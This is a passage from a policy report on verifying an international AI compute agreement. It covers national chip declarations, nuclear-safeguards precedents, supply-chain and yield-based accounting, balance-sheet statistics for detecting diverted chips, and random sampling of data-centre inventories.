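Besides a list of clusters, a national account needs every site to report its stock for the same date, because the stock grows quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, which is about 2% a week. At that rate, a state with two million H100s that counted a week late would be off by more than 40,000 chips, or about eleven significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

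The declaration also has to cover chips that nobody is using yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running, and the other fifth were in warehouses, server factories and unfinished data centres. These figures exclude manufacturers' unsold stock. Nvidia's inventory alone was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The declaration must also include broken chips, since the draft treats them as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

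The hypothetical state from the first section, which declared 1,000,000 chips, might summarise its stock like this:

| Status on the cut-off date | Chips |
|---|---|
| Running in 12 large data centres | 680,000 |
| Running at 140 smaller sites | 110,000 |
| On the way to buyers or in server factories | 120,000 |
| In storage, including spares | 75,000 |
| Broken or retired, awaiting certified destruction | 15,000 |
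| Total | 1,000,000 |

Behind each line would be a list of sites, exact chip variants and serial numbers.

### What a visit can test

Inspectors can check whether this declaration is correct by visiting the sites. If the state lists 20,000 chips in a building, they can read the serial numbers on a random sample and see whether the models and links match the register.

Inspectors could visit all 152 declared data centres and still not find the 100,000 chips in the undeclared warehouse. To check that the declaration is complete, they need outside evidence of how many chips the state could have acquired. In the early 1990s the IAEA had to judge two first declarations on this kind of evidence, with very different results.

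### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, and it filed its first report on 30 October. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the report was complete, because South Africa had run a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria without safeguards. The plant had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 until it closed in February 1990, apart from one long interruption.

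An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one. The uranium-235 in the two streams has to add up to the amount that went in. Inspectors used the plant's daily operating records to calculate how much enriched uranium it could have made, and their first result did not agree with the declaration. This calculation is very sensitive to the uranium-235 content of the depleted stream. If a plant has produced 500 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in that content amounts to 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities.

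On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The first report had included the uranium from the weapons but not mentioned the weapons themselves. The government then opened the former weapons sites to inspectors and let them interview staff. In September 1993, after more work on the records and the depleted uranium, the IAEA reported that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. It had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

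This took nearly two years, even though it involved only one small plant and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed. A similar discrepancy under a less helpful government might never have been resolved.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. In its first report, on 4 May, it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. It said it had extracted this from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

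Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory where the work had taken place and analysed samples of the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with half of it gone after about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, which then builds up again, so inspectors could use the amount present to estimate roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples indicated several extractions between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel. North Korea had therefore probably extracted more plutonium than it declared, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

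To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste, partly on the basis of American satellite images. North Korea refused. The agency formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, and on 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that could have revealed how much plutonium the reactor had made. American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

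Inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, using a few samples. But measuring the omission required access that only North Korea could grant.

### Rebuilding the history of chip production

Chips have no equivalent of americium, so inspectors would depend on records, as they did in South Africa. Factories log the silicon they process, packaging plants log the memory they attach, and sellers keep invoices and warranty files. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales data from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the data without seeing complete customer lists.

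For imported chips, these records are harder to falsify than South Africa's were. South Africa owned its enrichment plant's logs, whereas the records of an H100 are spread among companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and wherever the servers were assembled. A state would have to get all of those companies to agree on the same false figure. Chips that a state designs, makes and sells at home lack this advantage, because one government has power over every record.

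Comparing a company's chip purchases with the chips on its premises can already expose a gap. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

Negotiators could also require companies to preserve their production and sales records from the day an agreement is signed, or earlier. South Africa had destroyed much of the paperwork on its weapons, but the enrichment plant's logs survived. Without them, the IAEA could hardly have attempted its calculation.

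### A trial run with public data

Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership show how much such a reconstruction can establish without access to company records. The table breaks down the end-of-2025 total that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI | 0.85 |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 0.55 |
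| Chinese customers | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

The first line comes from the 71% share that Epoch AI gives for the five large American companies. The first three lines add up to the 15.7 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count as traced, so their figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although they call them chips. The number of physical chips is different. For instance, CoreWeave's 0.85 million H100-equivalents were only about 520,000 chips, because many were newer models.

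The untraced remainder of 4.5 million is too high for a national account because it includes the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI knows are Chinese-owned, even though it can't name the companies. At most 3.36 million chips have no clear nationality, and most of those probably belong to smaller cloud companies, businesses and research laboratories.

The data are much less complete on where the chips are. Epoch AI does not track which country a chip is in, and American companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the total. The other 17 million are publicly known only from sales.

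The figures are also out of date, because the ownership data stop at the end of 2025. Li estimates that the world's 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Extrapolating at that rate from 20.2 million H100-equivalents gives roughly 33 million by mid-2026.

### How uncertain the estimates are

In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the "Other" category, and the total, by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. If Koopmanschap and Barten's figures predate the correction, the figure in the last line of the table should be closer to 2.4 million.

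The division among owners rests on indirect evidence. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made. Chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, may make up as much as half of the last line.

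Some estimates have much narrower ranges than others. For Google's own TPUs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Its estimate for CoreWeave is 520,000 chips, with a range of 507,000 to 534,000. CoreWeave published its chip count and power capacity for the end of 2023 and 2024, and its power capacity for each quarter of 2025. From the 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2024, Epoch AI calculated that each chip needed about 1,470 watts of capacity. It used this number, and similar ones for newer chips, to convert the 2025 power capacity into chips. As a check, it estimated that these chips should have earned $4.93 billion in revenue in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

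Whether inspectors noticed the warehouse would depend on the precision of their estimate. The hypothetical state has 1,100,000 chips but declares 1,000,000. If inspectors could estimate its stock only as well as Epoch AI estimates Google's, their range would be about 870,000 to 1,270,000, and the declaration would look plausible. If their estimate were as precise as the one for CoreWeave, the range would be about 1,070,000 to 1,130,000, and the state would have to explain a gap of at least 70,000 chips.

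An explanation that missing chips were scrapped might be honest. Companies threw away old chips before the agreement without having the disposal certified, and inspectors can't distinguish a scrapped chip from a hidden one if neither left a record. Even the better estimate is uncertain by almost 30,000 chips in each direction, which is about eight significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. At that limit, comparing totals could expose a large omission but could not rule out small ones.

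### Searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors can't tell from a gap in the totals where to look. Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chips, first for a government searching its own territory and then for foreign inspectors checking its work. The table gives the smallest cluster, in H100-equivalents, for which they consider each of seven methods "very useful".

| Method | Own government | Foreign inspectors |
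|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Monitoring electricity use | None | 10,000 |
| Physical inspections | 100 | 100 |
| Sales and supply-chain records | 1,000 | 16 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 | None |
| Whistleblowers | None | 16 |
| Monitoring the black market | 16 | 16 |

These ratings are judgements, and some look optimistic. Inspectors can confirm a cluster of 100 chips only after other evidence has led them to the building. It is also unclear why sales records would be more useful to foreigners than to the domestic government, which can demand them.

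The evidence is best for satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Satellites also need no permission from the state being observed, whereas aircraft need access to its airspace and power monitoring needs help from its utilities.

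Electricity records are harder to interpret. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy for a utility to spot, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and large hospital campuses produce similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Scher and colleagues would therefore use power data to choose which sites to inspect, including those, such as aluminium smelters, that have a legitimate reason to use a lot of electricity.

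Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Inspectors could not rule out larger concealed sites, although one with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. If about a million chips remain untraced in the ownership data after further research, no hidden cluster can be much larger than that.

The limit of 10,000 chips is too high for most proposed agreements. Ten thousand H100s at 35% utilisation would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 33 days, and the significant quantity for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is only 3,700 chips. Searching for buildings helps most when the limit is 10<sup>27</sup> operations, because a secret project would need hundreds of thousands of chips to reach it in 90 days.

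The search for smaller sites depends largely on people. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers because governments would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI, and because even a secretive project needs a large staff. The argument is plausible for countries where employees can safely speak to outsiders, but much weaker for a state like North Korea, where the evidence came from samples and satellite images.

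### Declaring in stages

Scher and colleagues would bring the largest clusters under monitoring first. Their schedule closely follows the time a cluster would need to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft's limit on training runs.

| Clusters larger than (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
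| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadline matches the time needed for a banned run only for the smallest cluster in each row. A cluster of 9,000 chips has until the tenth day but could finish a banned run in about 31 hours. Still, a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so the first day's work would cover most of the stock. Inspectors would go to the major data centres immediately to stop anyone from removing chips before the count.

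Scher and colleagues acknowledge that declaring chips in stages gives a state more time to hide them. It also makes omissions easier to correct quietly. A government that left out a 3,000-chip site on the tenth day could include it with the smaller clusters on the hundredth, and nobody would have to admit a mistake unless inspectors asked when it had learned of the site. This helps an honest government, but it also lets a dishonest one wait to see how good the inspectors are.

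The schedule also conflicts with the draft's deadline. Every state must register all its covered clusters within 120 days, but the schedule allows two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips. Many governments would file incomplete registers in good faith, so the agreement needs a way to correct those registers.

### Making it safe to admit an omission

A grace period is a fixed time after the first declaration during which a state can add forgotten chips without penalty. Suppose a government discovers that it omitted 5,000 chips and thinks inspectors have a 20% chance of finding out. The agreement cuts a state's allowance by 50,000 chips if inspectors find an omission and by 10,000 if the state reports it. If the government stays quiet, it loses 10,000 chips of allowance on average. If it reports the omission, it loses the same amount and the 5,000 chips also come under monitoring, so it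 has a reason to stay quiet. During a grace period, it would lose only the secret use of the 5,000 chips by reporting them, so reporting is the better choice.

A grace period works for mistakes, but a state that hid 100,000 chips on purpose would stay silent with or without one. Confessing would end its secret use of the chips, which it presumably values at far more than the expected penalty of 10,000. To get it to confess, the parties would have to increase the chance of discovery or make the penalty grow with the size of the omission.

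If a state could correct its first declaration as often as it liked without penalty, it could leave chips out and add them only when inspectors came close to finding them. Syria, for example, amended its 2013 declaration of chemical weapons more than a dozen times over the following years, often after inspectors had raised questions, and they still did not consider it complete. A correction should therefore be exempt from penalty only if the state makes it before inspectors ask about the site or the chips concerned.

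The order in which the parties exchange information matters because a state that saw the inspectors' estimate of its stock first could declare just enough chips to match it. Inspectors could instead deposit a sealed estimate before the declarations arrive and open it when the grace period ends. A state that had left chips out would then have to decide whether to correct its declaration without knowing the inspectors' estimate.

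The parties could also limit free corrections by size. A ministry may easily overlook 800 chips at a university, but it is unlikely to overlook 50,000. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the parties might accept corrections below the significant quantity of 3,700 chips with a short written explanation, and require access to the site and its purchase records for anything larger. They would also need to cap the total number of chips a state can add through small corrections, or it could report a large hidden stock in pieces.

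Companies and individuals need their own reasons to report their chips, since a government can declare only the chips it knows about. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in monitored facilities with subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. These payments would be most useful for uncovering clusters of 100 chips or fewer, which are the hardest to find by satellite.

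## Balancing the account against production, trade and scrapping

After inspectors accept a baseline, the state has to keep it up to date by reporting every chip it gains or loses. States already do this for nuclear material, because safeguards require each of them to run a national accounting system (IAEA, *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, 2008). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend a similar approach for AI, in which inspectors locate the chips once and then monitor them. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because several small sites may soon be able to train one model together, while the chips all come from a few suppliers.

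### The balance equation

The calculation for nuclear material appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*. In simpler letters it is:

U = (B + A − R) − C

B is the stock at the start of the period, A is the additions, R is the removals, and C is the stock counted at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, and U is the unaccounted-for amount. The closing count becomes the opening stock for the next period.

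The IAEA sorts additions and removals into types, each with its own code. Most have a counterpart for chips.

| Entry in a nuclear account | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|
| Import or export | Chips that cross a border |
| Nuclear production, such as plutonium forming in a reactor | Newly finished chips |
| Nuclear loss, such as radioactive decay | None, because a broken chip is still an object |
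| Measured discard, which nobody can use again | Certified destruction |
| Retained waste, which stays in storage | Broken chips awaiting destruction |
| Exemption of small amounts | Chips in groups too small for the agreement to cover |
| Accidental gain | Chips that turn up in a storeroom |
| Other loss, including theft | Fire, accidents and theft |

Stolen chips should stay on the books until someone finds them, so that they count as unaccounted for. The IAEA lists theft of nuclear material as a removal, but if a state could deduct 5,000 stolen chips from its book inventory, the account would balance while the chips were still working somewhere.

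The IAEA also divides each country into "material balance areas", each with its own balance, where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves and count the stock when necessary. For chips, a factory, a packaging plant or a data centre could be one area. If 2,000 chips were missing from the balance of one packaging plant, inspectors would know where to look, which they would not if they had only a national total.

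### Numbered chips and unnumbered dies

Under the Department of Energy's definition, the gap should be zero where operators handle only sealed items, such as fuel rods. Any other result means something has gone wrong, perhaps only in the bookkeeping. But some gap is normal in a plant that processes liquid or powder.

Finished chips, like fuel rods, are separate items, so a careful count of 10,000 chips should give 10,000. If the count is 9,800, someone failed to record a shipment, or 200 chips were stolen, scrapped without a record or deliberately hidden. With serial numbers, inspectors can also identify which 200 are missing and who last held them.

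A chip factory prints dozens of dies on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and many of them do not work. Until someone has tested the dies and built the good ones into numbered chips, part of the factory's output has to be estimated. The error in that estimate largely determines how well a state with its own chip factories can balance its account.

### From wafers to finished chips

Inspectors can compare the records of each company in the supply chain with those of the next.

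| Record | What it gives | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | The most dies the factory could have made | Purchases of blank wafers, machine logs |
| Wafer tests | Working dies | The number of rejected dies |
| Packaging logs | Dies joined to memory | Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory |
| Final tests | Finished chips, by serial number | Shipments |
| Shipping and customs papers | Chips sent abroad | The importing country's papers |
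| Buyers' receipts | Chips delivered | A count at the data centre |

Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring begin with memory production, die fabrication and the steps after them, along with the supply of extreme-ultraviolet machines. Under their draft, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Baker adds a check on what factories buy, since a plant that under-reports its output still needs silicon and chemicals for the unreported chips.

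Suppose a state's factories start 15,000 wafers in a year. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so the wafers could hold about 900,000. If 70% of the dies work, the factories have about 630,000 good ones. If 95% of those survive packaging and the final test, the state gains about 600,000 chips.

The two percentages, called yields, are the weak point. Chipmakers rarely publish them, and they change as a factory gains experience.

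| What inspectors know | Share of dies that work | Share that survive packaging and final test | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a plausible range | 60–80% | 92–98% | 497,000–706,000 |
| The factory's test results | 69–71% | 94.5–95.5% | 587,000–610,000 |

With only a plausible range, the estimate is uncertain by about 100,000 chips in each direction, or 28 significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With the test results, the uncertainty falls to about 12,000 chips.

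A state could exploit this by understating its yield. If it reported that 67% of the dies worked instead of 70%, it could hide about 25,700 finished chips. An annual stock count would not expose them, because they were never entered in the books.

Inspectors have two good ways to catch this. The first is to count the rejected dies. A yield of 67% would leave 297,000 faulty dies, but the factory's bins would hold only 270,000. This works only if the factory must report which imperfect dies it sold in slower products and keep its rejects until inspectors have counted them. Nvidia switches on only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on an H100's die so that it can sell dies with a few defects. A die that fails the test for one product may therefore pass the test for another.

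The other way is to count memory stacks. Each H100 uses five, so packaging 630,000 dies takes 3,150,000 stacks. If the factory claimed only 603,000 good dies, it would account for only 3,015,000 stacks. It would have to explain what happened to the other 135,000, and inspectors could ask to see any it said were in storage. If 1% of all stacks were faulty or went missing, the comparison would be off by about 6,300 chips, half the error of the yield estimate. Like checks on other supply records, this one is much stronger for imported memory than for memory the state makes itself.

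Timing can cause a larger error than either yield. Making a wafer takes three months or more, and packaging and testing add several weeks. Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers a month until August and 1,750 a month from September. It starts 15,000 wafers in the calendar year, but with a four-month delay, the chips it finishes that year come from only 12,000. An inspector who ignored the delay would expect about 120,000 more finished chips than the factory had made, because those chips were still on the production line. The factory therefore also has to count its unfinished wafers on the closing date.

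### Imports and exports

Customs papers are useful because two governments hold them, but they were not designed for counting AI chips. Customs codes group AI servers with other computers, and a form may give a shipment's value and weight without the chip model. For example, the form for a shipment of 37,500 servers with eight chips each could list 37,500 items, although the shipment contains 300,000 chips.

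Estimating the number of chips from the value of imports is also unreliable. At about $31,000 for an H100, imports worth $9.4 billion would be about 300,000 chips. With a 10% discount, the same sum would buy 333,000. Inspectors therefore need packing lists with serial numbers, and can use customs data to check that no large shipment is missing from the lists.

Chips in transit on the closing date can also leave the accounts unbalanced. If 9,000 chips leave one country on 28 December and arrive in another on 4 January, the first country records an export and the second records nothing until the next year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce this problem by requiring 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body for every transfer. Inspectors could watch the chips leave, and both governments would have to agree with the technical body on the route, who holds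 the chips on the way and how the receiving side confirms their arrival.

Baker would put a time limit on transit and allow cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles. He also suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Otherwise, an operator who was missing a chip could always claim to have just shipped it.

None of these records covers smuggling well. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. A smuggled chip should appear as a shortage in the account of the country it left, but the receiving country's account will show no discrepancy unless inspectors find the chip.

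### Chips that break, change hands or get scrapped

A state with two million chips will lose some to ordinary failure, but the failure rate is uncertain enough that a large diversion could pass as ordinary losses. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. It traced 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a different chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year. The true rate of permanent failure must be lower, since engineers can often clear a fault by restarting the chip, and one chip can cause several interruptions.

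If the true annual failure rate were 3%, a state with two million chips would lose 60,000 a year. If it claimed 9%, it could write off 180,000 and keep 120,000 chips that still worked. Inspectors could not disprove the claim from failure statistics alone.

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so claiming that chips have broken would not reduce the count. The draft also forbids salvaging or reselling parts without permission. The ban on salvage matters because a repair shop can often combine parts from two broken boards into one that works.

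Keeping broken chips in the inventory until inspectors certify their destruction is stricter than the nuclear practice for retained waste, which the IAEA keeps under safeguards but removes from the area's inventory. Under a cap, it also gives a state a reason to destroy broken chips promptly, because each one uses up part of its allowance. If 60,000 chips broke each year, inspectors would have to certify an average of about 230 per working day, but they could do this in monthly visits, watching about 5,000 go through a shredder each time.

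Certification is vulnerable to copied labels, just as a visual count is, because inspectors cannot read a dead chip's electronic number. Factories could reduce the risk by photographing small irregularities on each chip's package before shipping it. The IAEA identifies some of its seals similarly, by unique markings on their bodies.

Baker mentions that it would be cheaper to store old chips until they are obsolete and then destroy them. That works only while faster chips keep arriving.

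When a data centre returns a broken chip under warranty to a manufacturer abroad and receives a replacement, it should record one export and one import. If it records only the import, the book inventory is one chip too high, and 20,000 such mistakes would look like 20,000 missing chips. If it records only the export, the book inventory is one chip too low, and the state can remove a working chip without creating a gap.

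Resale inside the country does not change the national total. But the ledger needs a separate line for chips sold in groups too small for the draft treaty's register, or every such sale will look like a loss.

### A full ledger

The following account puts these entries together for one hypothetical state over one year.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 |
| Produced | + 600,000 |
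| Imported | + 300,000 |
| Exported | − 150,000 |
| Destroyed, with certificates | − 60,000 |
| Book inventory | 2,690,000 |
| Counted closing stock | 2,655,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 35,000 |

The gap is 1.3% of the book inventory. If the chips are H100s, 35,000 of them equal about nine significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and about a tenth of one under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>.

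Whether the gap means anything depends on the errors in the entries. Suppose the production figure is the inspectors' own estimate from wafer records, with a standard error, or typical error, of 12,000. The standard error is 10,000 for the trade figures, and 5,000 for the year-end counts and destruction records together. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is less than their sum:

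√(12,000² + 10,000² + 5,000²) ≈ 16,400

The gap of 35,000 chips is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If no chips were missing, random errors would produce a gap that large about once in 60 years.

The usual test sets an alarm level that an honest state's account would exceed only 5% of the time. Only shortages count, so the level is 1.645 standard errors, or about 27,000 chips. The state's gap exceeds this level. If the level were three standard errors, or 49,000 chips, the same account would pass.

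Inspectors could also check the closing count against cloud companies' billing records. These companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, and Ansari rates such records as usable today. A company that bills customers for 38 million chip-hours in a 30-day month must have at least 52,778 chips, so a count of 50,000 would be too low. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and an owner who runs chips for itself has no billing records.

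### False alarms and missed losses

A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses larger losses.

| Alarm when the gap exceeds | Chance of a false alarm | Loss that sets off the alarm 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 (1.645 standard errors) | 5% | 48,000 |
| 49,000 (3 standard errors) | 0.13% | 70,000 |

If 20 honest states with accounts like this one closed them once a year, the 5% test would produce about one false alarm a year, and the three-error test about one every 37 years. An agreement that used the 5% test and treated every alarm as cheating would probably not last, so an alarm should lead to questions, not penalties.

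Neither test is much use for the lower limits on training. If the state had diverted one significant quantity of 3,700 chips, the 5% test would raise the alarm about 8% of the time, barely more often than if it had diverted none. To detect that loss 90% of the time, inspectors would have to cut the combined error from 16,400 chips to under 1,300.

Better yield estimates alone would not be enough, because the trade records would still be off by 10,000. The parties would have to replace estimates with lists of serial numbers for every chip the state makes, imports, exports or destroys. By comparing the lists, inspectors would be able to identify each of the 35,000 chips in the gap and its last known holder. The statistical test would no longer be the right tool, because complete lists would show whether any individual chip was missing, regardless of the total.

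Serial numbers would also expose substitutions. If the state diverted 35,000 new chips and replaced them with 35,000 old ones that it had left out of its baseline, the total would still balance, but inspectors would find chips in the data centres whose serial numbers were not on the list.

The test also assumes that errors are random and as likely to be too high as too low, but some are not. Companies forget to report scrapped chips far more often than they report scrapping chips they still have, so honest states' accounts will tend to show shortages. After a few years, inspectors could estimate the usual shortage and allow for it, but if a state had diverted chips from the start, the allowance would include those diversions.

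### Small losses that repeat

A state that knows the alarm level is 27,000 chips can keep each year's gap below it. Suppose the yearly gaps are 12,000, 21,000, 9,000, 18,000 and 15,000 chips. The account passes every year, but 75,000 chips are missing after five years.

Inspectors can catch this by testing the running total. Random errors partly cancel over time, so the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of years. After five years it is about 37,000, rather than the 82,000 it would be if no errors cancelled. The running total of 75,000 exceeds the 5% alarm level, which is about 60,000.

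Suppose the state takes 15,000 chips a year for five years, and inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole period with either method. A single test of the five-year total would catch the state about 66% of the time, compared with about 34% for separate yearly tests. If inspectors also tested the running total every year, they would have to raise the alarm threshold slightly, because each test is another chance for a false alarm.

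How much a multi-year balance helps depends on the kind of error. A mistake in a year-end count cancels out, because the same count closes one year and opens the next. If the count is 5,000 too low, this year's gap is 5,000 too large and next year's is 5,000 too small. A persistent mistake in the yield accumulates. If inspectors overestimate production by 12,000 chips every year, their total is 60,000 too high after five years. A five-year test that allows for an error of that size would catch the state less than a third of the time. Counting rejected dies, which helps correct the yield estimate, is therefore worth more over several years than a one-year balance suggests.

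A running total is also too slow to enforce a low limit on training. With the first year's 15,000 chips, the state could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 22 days, years before the total would expose it. If the limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, reaching it would take more than a year even with all 75,000 chips, so inspectors might still act in time.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its plant at Tokai, which extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that a government ministry denied anyone had illicitly removed plutonium. Other newspapers, including Dawn, pointed out that the missing amount was enough for 25 nuclear bombs. The shortfall was about 3% of the expected total,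 whereas the normal error in measuring liquid plutonium is 1% or less, according to OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium*.

The government had compared the amount of plutonium the plant extracted with an estimate of how much the reactors had made. This is the same kind of comparison as estimating chips from wafers, and it failed for similar reasons. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) summarised the revised account that the ministry published in April.

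| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Mixed into highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed in storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

The ministry attributed the original figure to a calculation error and pointed out how hard it is to estimate the plutonium that forms in a reactor. It said the IAEA had endorsed the new figures.

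More than half of the missing plutonium was in the waste, which the operator had measured badly for years. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but agreed with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste only in 1996. By 1998 the samples had shown that the operator's declarations were wrong. While the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, the agency and the Japanese authorities worked on better measurements. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

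Over 26 years, the shortfall averaged about 8 kg a year, which is the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium. A gap of that size would be easy to dismiss as measurement error in any single year.

The final 59 kg is less than 1% of the plutonium the plant handled, so it is within the normal error. But it is more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not rule out a diversion. The agency's confidence presumably also rested on its cameras, seals and inspections.

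Gaps at Tokai have had other innocent causes. In 1994 officials admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 sealed work cabinets on a fuel production line, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for* (1994). A gap can also be a surplus. In 2005 the extraction plant's books showed 0.6 kg more plutonium than there should have been, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* by CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that monitors the nuclear industry.

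The ledger's gap of 35,000 chips could shrink in the same way. Suppose inspectors count the rejected dies and find that the true yield was one percentage point lower than assumed, so about 8,500 of the chips never existed. Another 10,500 were warranty returns that nobody recorded as exports, and 5,000 were on aircraft on the closing date. Companies say they scrapped 4,000 without certificates, and the last 7,000 are unexplained. Chips scrapped without certificates still count as missing, so 11,000 would remain unaccounted for. That is well within the inspectors' initial error of 16,400, but it is about three significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

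## Inspecting declared data centres by random sample

The closing stock in a state's yearly account comes from its data centre operators, who must record the serial number of every chip they hold. In the last example they counted 2,655,000 chips, which inspectors could hardly recount. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, including the logs of what each chip has computed. At that rate a complete check could take as many as 2,655 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

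Inspectors can check a random sample of the operators' list. If much of the list is false, even a small sample will probably include a false entry.

### How many chips to check

The IAEA works out the size of its samples with an approximate formula, which is also the starting point for Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*:

n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

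N is the number of items on the list, and d is the number of faulty ones. Inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing every faulty item, and n is the number of items they have to check. If they want a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item, β is 0.05.

When inspectors pick n items out of N, each faulty item has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. If the faulty items escaped independently, the chance that all d of them did would be (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The escapes are not quite independent, but the resulting error is tiny. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method saves at most three checks in every case relevant to safeguards.

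If 1,000 of the 50,000 chips declared in a hall are missing or false, inspectors must check a random sample of 50,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup>), or about 150 chips, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. On average, three of the 150 would be missing or false.

Inspectors have to choose d before they arrive, since they don't know how many chips are missing. The IAEA sets it at the number of faulty items that would add up to a significant quantity. The choice greatly affects the amount of work, as the table shows for the same hall.

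| Missing or false chips | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 3,700 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 150 |
| 100 | 1,476 |
| 10 | 12,944 |

The 95% is the chance of catching a state that has removed 1,000 chips, not the chance that the state is honest. If only 100 chips were missing, a sample of 150 would fail to detect it 74% of the time.

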